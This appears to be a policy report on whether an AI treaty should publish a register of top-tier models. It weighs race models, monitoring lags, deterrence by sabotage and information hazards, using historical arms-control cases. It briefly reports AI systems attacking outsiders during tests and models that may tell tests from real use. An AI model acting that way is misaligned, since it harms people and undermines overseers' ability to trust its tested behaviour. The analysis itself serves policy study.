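The effect of openness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942, American scientists could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and the government was spending heavily in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages and can do harm near the end. This is a problem for a top-tier register, which would have little to publish until developers reached the capabilities that people worry about most.

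Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in a summary for general readers that capability information is a hazard only in a highly decisive race. They note that leading AI laboratories have regularly published results while still investing in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They also warn against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs.

One extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues fits AI better than the basic version, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Several AI companies run powerful systems at the same time, and systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders during tests. The extension lets the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, which has two opposing effects. Each state bears less of the consequences of its own choice, which tempts it to be careless, but weaker states can have reason to take more care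 because their precautions now matter even if they lose. The first effect is stronger, so the risk rises whether information is public, private or absent.

### Four races from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases, sorted by the size of the gap between rivals and whether it was public.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
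| Public | The space race: high risk | States without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race is the best fit. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After Sputnik's launch, he made the delayed American programme urgent. Its first attempt failed that December, but it launched a satellite within four months of Sputnik. The American government already knew that its close rival was working on a satellite, yet the rival's public success still made it hurry. A top-tier entry for an unreleased model could have a similar effect.

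Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up in the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed they were far ahead. That mistake may have started the race, but most of the build-up came after it had been corrected. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40, yet it went on to produce more than 1,000 by 1965.

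South Africa's secrecy avoided provoking rivals, but it is hard to identify a close rival that would otherwise have raced. States without nuclear weapons also had many reasons not to build them, including alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions. The four cases show that the model's mechanisms could operate in real races, but they were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence about how often its predictions are correct.

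### Does proof that something can be built encourage racing?

A register entry could also show that a level of capability is achievable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states have more incentive to race when they are certain that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all valuable mental work) is feasible. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its main argument is that banning superintelligence could serve states' own interests, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

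In their model, two states each choose to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. Technological uncertainty sets how unpredictable the race is. When the two states are level and the loser of a safe race gets nothing, more uncertainty makes a joint pause easier to keep. With uncertainty at 0.1, neither state would break the pause as long as C is at least 1.6. With uncertainty at 0.2, a C of about 0.8 is enough.

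The uncertainty parameter is the inverse of decisiveness, so values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. It affects only which of the two states wins. One of them always does in the model's equations, so the parameter doesn't represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The result supports what Emery-Xu and colleagues found about decisive races, but it provides little evidence about feasibility.

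A model of feasibility would need a separate probability, q, that the technology can be built. If racing costs K and brings an expected net gain G if the technology is possible, a state would race when qG is greater than K. A register entry that raised q could therefore lead a state to start an expensive programme it had previously considered a gamble. The effect would be strongest for governments and companies well behind the leaders, because the leaders' own results have usually given them a high q already.

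In the preprint's model, if one state has a lead of 0.1 and uncertainty is 0.1, the leader will keep to a joint pause if C is at least 0.4. The laggard will do so only if C is at least 2.8, because racing while the leader pauses can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. A visible gap thus makes the leader more careful but the laggard harder to restrain, which is a problem for a treaty that needs both sides to hold back. This is compatible with the finding that races between distant rivals are safer on average, since a distant laggard seldom wins.

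Roussel and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a moratorium more stable. They did not test this conjecture and leave it for later work.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time, while the models so far treat a race as a single decision. Each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm's technology advances, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

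If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. Beyond that point, a firm left racing alone would want to stop too, so its rival can stop first without fear of being left behind. If the news arrives too late, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues.

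The result changes when a firm suspects that its rival might never stop. In one numerical example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Cooperation is still worth trying because the firm would gain much more from a joint stop than it would lose by stopping alone. Relative to the firm's current rate of profit, a joint stop is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74. The next table uses the paper's formulas to compare the firm's options at three speeds of detection.

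| Average delay before a stop becomes visible | Both stop at an agreed time | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 units of time | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 units | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, stopping at an agreed time is better for each than waiting for proof that the other has stopped. An early joint stop can therefore hold, though racing is also an equilibrium. With a detection delay of 1, waiting for proof is better, and neither firm finds it worthwhile to stop first, so both race to disaster in every equilibrium. With a delay of 0.33, early stopping becomes possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following. Stopping first is now better than racing forever, because a rational rival will notice quickly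 and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh put the two turning points at delays of about 2.3 and 0.56 units. Even past the second, two rational firms could still race forever, with a probability of up to 66% in the last row of the table. Somewhat faster monitoring can therefore be worse than slow monitoring when trust is low, and a treaty body that improved its monitoring in stages might pass through the dangerous range.

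An ordinary register would not shorten this delay, because it records only that a company has reached the top tier. A company that had since halted all training would have the same entry as one preparing its next model, so rivals could see that a company was ahead of them without knowing whether it was safe to stop. The paper's results on fast detection could apply only if the register also recorded halts that inspectors had confirmed.

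The model assumes that stopping is permanent, but OpenAI's pause in August 2026, for example, was temporary. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, there would no longer be a point at which they were guaranteed to stop, although the threat of resuming might also support stopping earlier. They are still working on that case.

A technology can also stay dangerous after development ends, as a finished AI model might if somebody stole it. In the formal analysis of this case, firms are restrained mainly by how fast the risk is growing. A severe but constant danger doesn't stop the race, and raising the overall level of risk can prolong it, because firms then have less of a future to protect.

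### Progress that rivals can't see

A second working paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), takes up the calls for pacing that followed Dario Amodei's essay. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate below full speed, and firms that pace themselves develop at exactly that rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster.

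The outcome depends first on how dangerous it is for development to outpace safety work. If the risk is low, the two firms can't sustain pacing, because either would profit by racing. If it is high, pacing can hold, and permanent racing by both is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

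Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag between internal progress and release. Until release, a new model doesn't affect profits or risk, and the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can use the lag to build a lead, which it keeps when the rival finds out and starts racing too. A longer lag makes this more tempting.

How much lag firms can tolerate depends on the risk. With the growth, discount and safety rates from one of the paper's examples, and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is impossible if the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time. Pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.09 time units at a risk of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a risk of 1 or more, it can survive any lag. The units are abstract and can't be converted into months, but the pattern shows that hidden progress matters only in the middle range, where the danger is serious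 but not overwhelming.

This is the most favourable result for disclosure in any of the models, and it concerns information that outsiders lack. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, as one way to shorten the lag. A register could also shorten it by listing models when they pass internal tests, but not by listing them at release, when the lag is already over.

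Tiers would still be a crude way to detect a firm breaking an agreed pace. A firm that sped up just after entering a tier could race unnoticed until it reached the next threshold. Above the highest threshold there would be no further entries, however large the lead became, so the register would not help two developers in the top tier notice any sooner that the other had sped up. Keeping them to an agreed pace would require continuing information about how fast each was moving, more like an inspection report than a list of names.

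Shorter lags make pacing possible but do not guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium with any lag, under a definition of equilibrium looser than the one the paper uses for the case without a lag. The model also assumes that both firms know where the safety line is and agree on the risk of crossing it. AI companies disagree about both, so one company might see a rival's new AI model as a breach of the agreed pace when the rival believed it was safe.

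That assumption points to an effect missing from all of these comparisons, which change what rivals know about each other while holding the danger fixed and known. A credible finding that a model had become dangerous might also change what developers believe about the technology. In the basic models in both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a higher risk favours restraint, and in the preprint by Roussel and colleagues a higher cost of catastrophe does the same. A rival could therefore learn two things from a top-tier entry, that it is behind and that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, and these could have opposite effects on its behaviour. A bare name and tier would make the first clear, but the second would depend on whether the rival believed the tests behind the listing.

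In all of these models, the results depend on what competitors know, and not on whether the public knows it too. A confidential file that rival developers could read would therefore affect the race as much as a public register.

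## What are the arguments for publishing who has reached the top tier?

A confidential file could inform rivals just as well as a public register, so supporters of a public register need to explain why ordinary people should see the names, or why publication is the best way to inform rivals and inspectors. They can argue that publication would hold companies and regulators to account, calm exaggerated fears, deter dangerous projects, and help prove that members are keeping to the treaty. The accountability argument most clearly depends on the public knowing the names, while the other three mainly need governments or inspectors to know them.

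### Accountability

One argument for publication is that voters and legislators can't weigh a danger they haven't heard of. In October 2024 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in Time magazine that AI companies tell the public when they first see a major new capability in a model, even one still in development. The two had disagreed about a California AI safety bill, so the idea had some appeal on both sides of the debate over regulation. A top-tier register would do much the same, but would use an official definition of a "major" capability.

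If the public knew which models had reached the top tier, a legislature might pay for more inspectors or require better protection against theft. Developers might also take more care, since they can underestimate their own models. For example, staff who wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use may put too much trust in its good behaviour during tests. Public evidence would also make it harder for a company or minister to defend weak precautions by doubting that the capability exists.

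The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument, because a US senator could hardly have opened his investigation if Hugging Face and OpenAI had both kept quiet. But he was investigating an actual attack, and a top-tier entry would show legislators only that a model might be able to carry out a similar one.

A regulator could instead brief ministers and a few legislators in confidence, much as California receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Officials could act on the briefing, but legislators couldn't cite it in open debate, and voters couldn't tell whether the government had ignored it.

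People who favour publishing capability results can accept that it speeds up AI development. They can argue that the effect is small because the leading companies are already spending about as fast as they can find chips and engineers. Extra enthusiasm then adds little, whereas clear evidence can change government policy a good deal. Slower progress later may also offset some of the speed-up, because early investment uses up the easiest improvements.

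Suppose that publication speeds up progress by ten days now and slows it by five days later. Society has five fewer days to prepare, but the later days may be more valuable, because researchers can then study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments are paying more attention. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, the gain and loss cancel out. If it is worth three times as much, publication is worthwhile even before counting any improvement in policy. But nobody has measured these quantities, and if the later slowdown never comes, the ten days are lost with nothing gained in return.

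This defence works better for early warnings than for top-tier entries. By the time a model reaches the top tier, the more valuable days may have arrived, leaving little time for progress to slow again. Supporters can also argue that publication mostly informs outsiders, since people who work with the models every day already know what they can do, but this is true only of models on sale.

Some developers have moved towards withholding information. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in a Time interview that the industry's culture of openly publishing its findings might need to end. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Competitors can use a developer's internal results to see which line of research is working and to persuade investors to fund it.

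A register entry that gives only a model's name and tier would do fairly little to help competitors technically or to improve accountability. Legislators may need to see test methods and examples of the model's work to judge whether the danger is real, but those details reveal far more to competitors.

On balance, the argument for disclosure supports publishing some information, though not always names. A count of top-tier models would be enough to show legislators that dangerous models exist. Names are needed when someone has to answer for a decision, because a committee can't summon an unnamed company. Outsiders also need them to check whether the regulator treats all developers alike.

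### Reassurance and the missile gap

Publishing the facts might also calm exaggerated fears. The best-known example of such fears is the missile gap, the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the resulting missile race to argue for disclosure. But American leaders learned the truth from secret intelligence, well before the public did.

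The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and according to some official American estimates he would have hundreds within a few years. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt this, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956 and had not found a large deployment. He couldn't publish the photographs without admitting to the flights, so his critics continued to cite the higher estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead in missiles an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

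Spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, helped settle inside the government whether there was a missile gap. By September 1961 American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The public learned more slowly. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. That October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike.

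Secret intelligence therefore corrected the government's mistake, and publication corrected the political debate, but neither stopped the American build-up. The facts in Gilpatric's speech reassured Americans but may have alarmed Soviet leaders, because they showed Khrushchev that the US government knew he was bluffing. Historians often cite the wish to make up for this exposed weakness as one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

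A register would probably be less convincing than photographs of launch sites. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which was stronger. A model's tier would not show how many copies a state could run or how its armed forces were using them.

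Good news also has to be able to change a government's decision. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence before its rivals do, and represents it as a game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
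| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, reassurance is useless, because a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account, partly because they think racing would expose even the likely winner to catastrophic risks.

Suppose those risks take 1.5 points off every payoff from racing. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. If its rival races, it still does better by racing too, getting 0.5 instead of 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing 2p + 0.5, so the country should hold back when p is above 50%. Credible evidence about the rival's intentions could now change its decision.

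A list of finished models would provide little of that evidence. A rival missing from the top tier might be holding back or halfway through a secret training run. An entry could also increase fear, as Sputnik did, if it showed that the rival was closer than people thought. Publication would help most when a government already has reassuring evidence but can't act on it because its public believes otherwise, as in 1960. In other cases, the evidence mainly has to reach the rival government in a form it trusts.

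### When states reveal their capabilities

A state can't deter its adversaries with a weapon they don't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically destroy all life on earth after an American nuclear attack, but hasn't yet told the Americans about it.

That device would still have worked if the Soviet Union had announced it, as would a new tank or missile. A cyber weapon may stop working once it is announced, because it often depends on a flaw that the other side can repair. Green and Long give the example of alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploited, it could fix them.

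Similarly, in the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make its submarines quieter or find some other answer. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

A government could announce that it has a secret weapon without explaining how it works, but its rival may not believe it. A demonstration would be more convincing and would also give the rival more to work with. Green and Long therefore suggest asking whether the capability is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. They contrast two American cases from the 1980s:

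- The United States allegedly developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so there was good reason to hide it.
- In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The method was not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its equipment and procedures.

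*Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, reaches a similar conclusion about long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and the rival may struggle to respond.

Governments can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union see that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding Soviet intelligence false technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth, though Soviet engineers might just have needed more time.

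A top-tier entry for an AI model might show that the model is very good at finding software flaws without identifying any flaw it had found. Other countries could strengthen their computer systems generally, but they wouldn't know which program to repair first. The state would therefore lose less by publishing the entry than by revealing a particular attack method. Better defences would also benefit everyone who uses the same software, even if they made the model less useful as a weapon.

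States like to choose when to reveal secret capabilities. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use a formal model to identify three situations in which revealing one during a crisis makes sense.

| Situation | Why a state would reveal the capability |
|---|---|
| It is much stronger than its rival realizes | To make the rival back down without a more direct show of force |
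| The two are about equally strong, and the rival is taking large risks | To make the rival reconsider and leave time for negotiation |
| A setback in another conflict has made it look weak | To persuade rivals that it is stronger than the setback suggests |

In the first situation, the strategy works only if the rival notices the new capability and revises its estimate of the military balance. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend combining the disclosure with diplomacy and other messages. They also warn that revealing a capability too early gives the rival time to copy or counter it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may reveal part of a capability so that rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

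A treaty register would remove much of governments' choice about disclosure, because a model would be listed when it met the criteria. The information would be more believable, since a government couldn't time its release to suit a crisis. But automatic listing would also give governments a reason to keep their most useful military models out of the treaty. This kind of deterrence only has to reach foreign leaders, and a state can do that through a private demonstration or a confidential treaty file. A public entry might still be useful if the state also wanted to reassure its allies.

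### Threatening to sabotage an AI breakout

A second kind of deterrence would stop a country from building a dangerous system at all. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state would not try to dominate others through AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

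A simple calculation shows how much the plan depends on seeing the project in time. Let d be the chance that rivals notice a breakout (a sudden or secret advance past the accepted limit) before it succeeds, and s the chance that sabotage then works. If the breakout is worth V to the state and failure costs it L, attempting it pays when:

(1 − ds)V > dsL

If the value of world domination (V) equals the loss from failure (L), the overall chance that an attempt is detected and successfully sabotaged must exceed 50% to deter a state from trying. With a 60% chance of detection and a 70% chance that sabotage works, the overall chance is only 42%, so the state would go ahead. If the chance of detection rises to 80%, the overall chance reaches 56%, which is enough to deter the state. But if V is three times L, the overall chance would have to exceed 75%, which is impossible even with perfect detection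 if sabotage works only 70% of the time.

Rivals would need to see large training projects while they were under way. They could look for chip purchases, heavy electricity use or unusual activity at data centres. A register that listed models after official testing would often come too late, because the state would already have the finished system and could have copied it to other sites.

A state under threat of attack needs to know what would trigger the attack and what it could safely do. Public tier criteria could help by giving every government the same description of a forbidden capability. A government could still dispute the test result, or suspect that a rival was using the treaty as an excuse to attack its industry.

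A public list could also help an attacker choose a target, because many large data centres are publicly known but outsiders may not know which company's project matters most. Major powers can probably learn this through spying, so the list would help weaker states and non-state groups more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested building data centres away from cities, which would reduce deaths from an attack but might make a government more willing to attack.

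That danger goes beyond sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, because a state may attack if it believes a rival's system would let the rival dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. They also cite an opposing view from James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even if he is right, this would give a government less reason to attack only if its leaders believed it.

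Publicity would make a threat of sabotage both more credible and harder to withdraw. A leader who has promised to stop any rival's top-tier military project will look weak if a register lists one and the leader does nothing, so the rival may take the promise more seriously. But if the listing is mistaken, or the project is less dangerous than it looked, the leader has less room to back down than after a confidential warning. This kind of deterrence depends on rival governments learning of projects early, and it is probably safer overall if the public doesn't learn of them at the same time.

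### Treaty compliance and the cost of transparency

Members of a treaty need a way to check whether the others are complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that the information used to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

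The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. If the technology is also widely used across the armed forces and the economy, closer inspection exposes more secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognize | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: states agreed limits without intrusive inspections at first | Battleships between the wars: states agreed limits and checked them through their own intelligence |
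| Military version hard to recognize | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: repeated negotiations failed |

Long-range missiles show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space missions, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. Soviet negotiators refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. The two countries then agreed to limit their missiles.

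Satellites became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and by the 1970s armed forces and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. Soviet negotiators wanted an anti-satellite agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans called a civilian craft. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing information. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

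Nuclear material also has peaceful and military uses, but states accepted inspectors because the industry is fairly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials still worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also thought inspections could show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, and so make Moscow less tempted to attack.

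AI looks most like the anti-satellite case. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software may be able to find them in an enemy's network, and companies and armed forces are adopting similar systems for many purposes. Inspectors who examined a model's code or training methods might learn valuable commercial and military secrets.

Tiered testing could make this easier. Inspectors could put the same questions to every model through a restricted connection and report only which tier it reached, without copying the model or seeing how its developer trained it. That would be enough to classify declared models, but not to show whether a state had declared all its models. To check that, inspectors would have to examine data centres and records of computing use, where they could learn much more than a model's tier. A public list of names would not solve this, because a state that hides a model would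 also leave it off the list.

The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so either could make faster progress if it broke the agreement. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch a leader that stayed paused. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months.

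In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. Gan's figures come from assumed values and are not forecasts. They also count only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But they show how badly a slow register could perform, because if officials took three months to test and list a secretly developed model, nearly half of a 6.89-month response time would be gone.

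Treaty members could get most of the assurance they need by sharing declarations and test results in confidence, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do. A public register could add a useful check, because employees who know that their laboratory has a top-tier model could see that it was missing and report it. If the register were confidential, they might assume that the company had already declared the model.

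## What could a public listing tell thieves, attackers and proliferators?

Some readers of a public register would want to steal a listed model, misuse it or build one like it. If a model was already on sale, they would learn very little from its entry that wasn't in its system card, but an entry for a secret model could show thieves which company to target.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the harms that true information can cause. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts or ideas matters most. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a bomb. Most of what a reader might learn from a register falls under these three types.

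| What a listing may reveal | Bostrom's type | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is feasible | Idea hazard | A government deciding whether to fund a programme |
| The capability deserves attention | Attention hazard | A group choosing among many ways to do harm |
| Who holds it | A small data hazard | A thief or spy choosing a target |
| How the developer obtained it | A larger data hazard | A laboratory trying to copy it |

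There is a documented case of an attention hazard. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of the group that merged with al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about chemical and biological weapons. He said they had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and described it in The Atlantic in 2004.

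Silence can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If a register suddenly left out a company everyone expected to see, foreign intelligence services might reason the same way.

### Novichok, from secrecy to the schedules

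The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are public, so a government that proposes adding a chemical also draws attention to it. For more than twenty years, this was one reason Western governments did not propose adding the Novichok nerve agents.

Soviet chemists developed these agents in secret from the 1970s. McLeish's *The Skripal case* traces public knowledge of them to newspaper articles in 1991 and 1992, including one by Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme. The Russian authorities arrested him in 1992 and dropped the case in 1994. In 1997, during the American debate over ratifying the Convention, the Washington Times published what it claimed were long extracts from a classified Pentagon digest on Russian chemical weapons.

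Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations for fear of exposing intelligence sources and publicising a new class of weapon. Russia gave a different explanation in a paper circulated by the OPCW in 2018, which was that changing the treaty at that stage could have delayed its start. Both reasons may have mattered, although Russia had an interest in giving the more innocent one.

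Mirzayanov published the agents' chemical structures in his book *State Secrets* in 2008. The following year, according to a leaked cable about the Australia Group, the U.S. State Department (2009) instructed its delegates to avoid any substantive discussion of the book. The group's member governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011 but had too little information to comment on their existence or properties, according to an OPCW paper for the treaty's 2013 review conference. The board made no specific recommendation to change the schedules. Published structures for the agents conflicted. The board could not tell which were right without data from a government that knew, and no government had publicly supplied any.

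On 4 March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer was also exposed, and all three survived. In June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle nearby that contained the same nerve agent, and Sturgess died on 8 July. Britain charged two Russians whom it identified as military intelligence officers. Russia denied any involvement.

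The two sides disagreed about how far knowledge of the agents had spread. In WGBH's *Nerve Agent Found In U.K. Is Rare And Definitely Russian* (2018), the chemical weapons expert Dan Kaszeta said he knew of nobody outside Russia who could make them. According to McLeish, a Russian defence ministry chemist told the OPCW's Executive Council that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make them. Russia needed other suspects, so its claim deserves little weight. Kaszeta could speak only for what he knew, but if he was right, there was still no known maker outside Russia ten years after Mirzayanov's book became available.

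The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal in November. The Council approved the three countries' proposal in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from that decision but did not block it, then objected formally in April after the Council had rejected the Russian proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the full membership. Russia dropped the most disputed part of its text, and the members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to guidance from the OPCW (2020).

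### What silence cost and what the listing revealed

The treaty's general ban already covered Novichok agents as weapons, so Russia should have declared any stocks when it joined. It declared none, according to Arms Control Today's *Banned Russian Toxin Used in UK Attack*. But until the rules changed in 2020, states did not have to report laboratories or small plants that handled the agents for permitted purposes, though they had to report those handling Schedule 1 chemicals. Even after that, they did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the agents were developed.

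Silence also left the OPCW badly prepared. When its scientists reviewed the literature in 2018, they found no data they could verify on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them, how to treat victims or what protective equipment would work. Britain's laboratory identified the type of agent within about a week, so this gap probably mattered more to the OPCW and to countries without such a laboratory. Governments could have narrowed the gap by briefing the OPCW in confidence.

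The lack of trusted information also made false claims easier to make. Russia cited scientific papers and patents to suggest that Western states might have invented the agents. Kelle finds that these publications did not support that conclusion, but few diplomats could have judged this for themselves.

The benefits of silence are harder to measure, because nobody can count the programmes that never started. By 2009 governments could no longer keep Mirzayanov's account secret, but they could avoid confirming it. Anyone considering funding a programme based on a defector's book would want to know whether experts took it seriously, and a Schedule 1 listing suggests that they do.

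The listing was otherwise fairly discreet. None of its entries explains how to make anything, and the official text does not use the word Novichok, although diplomats who supported the Western proposal used the word and said that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the listed families. That proposal described the families so broadly that, according to Kelle, even a partial count gives about 300 billion possible compounds. Its named examples had not appeared in earlier writing about Novichok, and critics objected that some of the compounds it covered might not be very toxic. The final text lost some of this discretion because it also includes narrower entries that Russia proposed.

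The OPCW did not release its scientists' report or the details of Russia's proposal. But Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the US Department of Commerce published the Russian list because it had to ask companies how the proposed controls would affect their business. An AI treaty body could face the same problem if a member's laws required public consultation or the release of official records.

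Research on the agents grew after 2018, though the listing was probably not the main cause. Kelle cites 15 later works as examples, among them advice for emergency staff, literature reviews, computer studies and laboratory experiments. Six appeared before the November 2019 vote. All five experimental works appeared after it, but the first came out in January 2020, so that research must have begun before the vote. The poisonings had already given scientists a strong reason to study the agents. Much of the new research concerned detection, treatment or decontamination, although some findings of this kind could also help an attacker.

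In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new controls took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on the schedules. The attackers may have chosen it for that reason or because they already had it. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that the new entries left dangerous loopholes. Anyone who reports a gap in a public list faces the same dilemma as the governments that stayed silent, because the report also reaches people who could exploit the gap.

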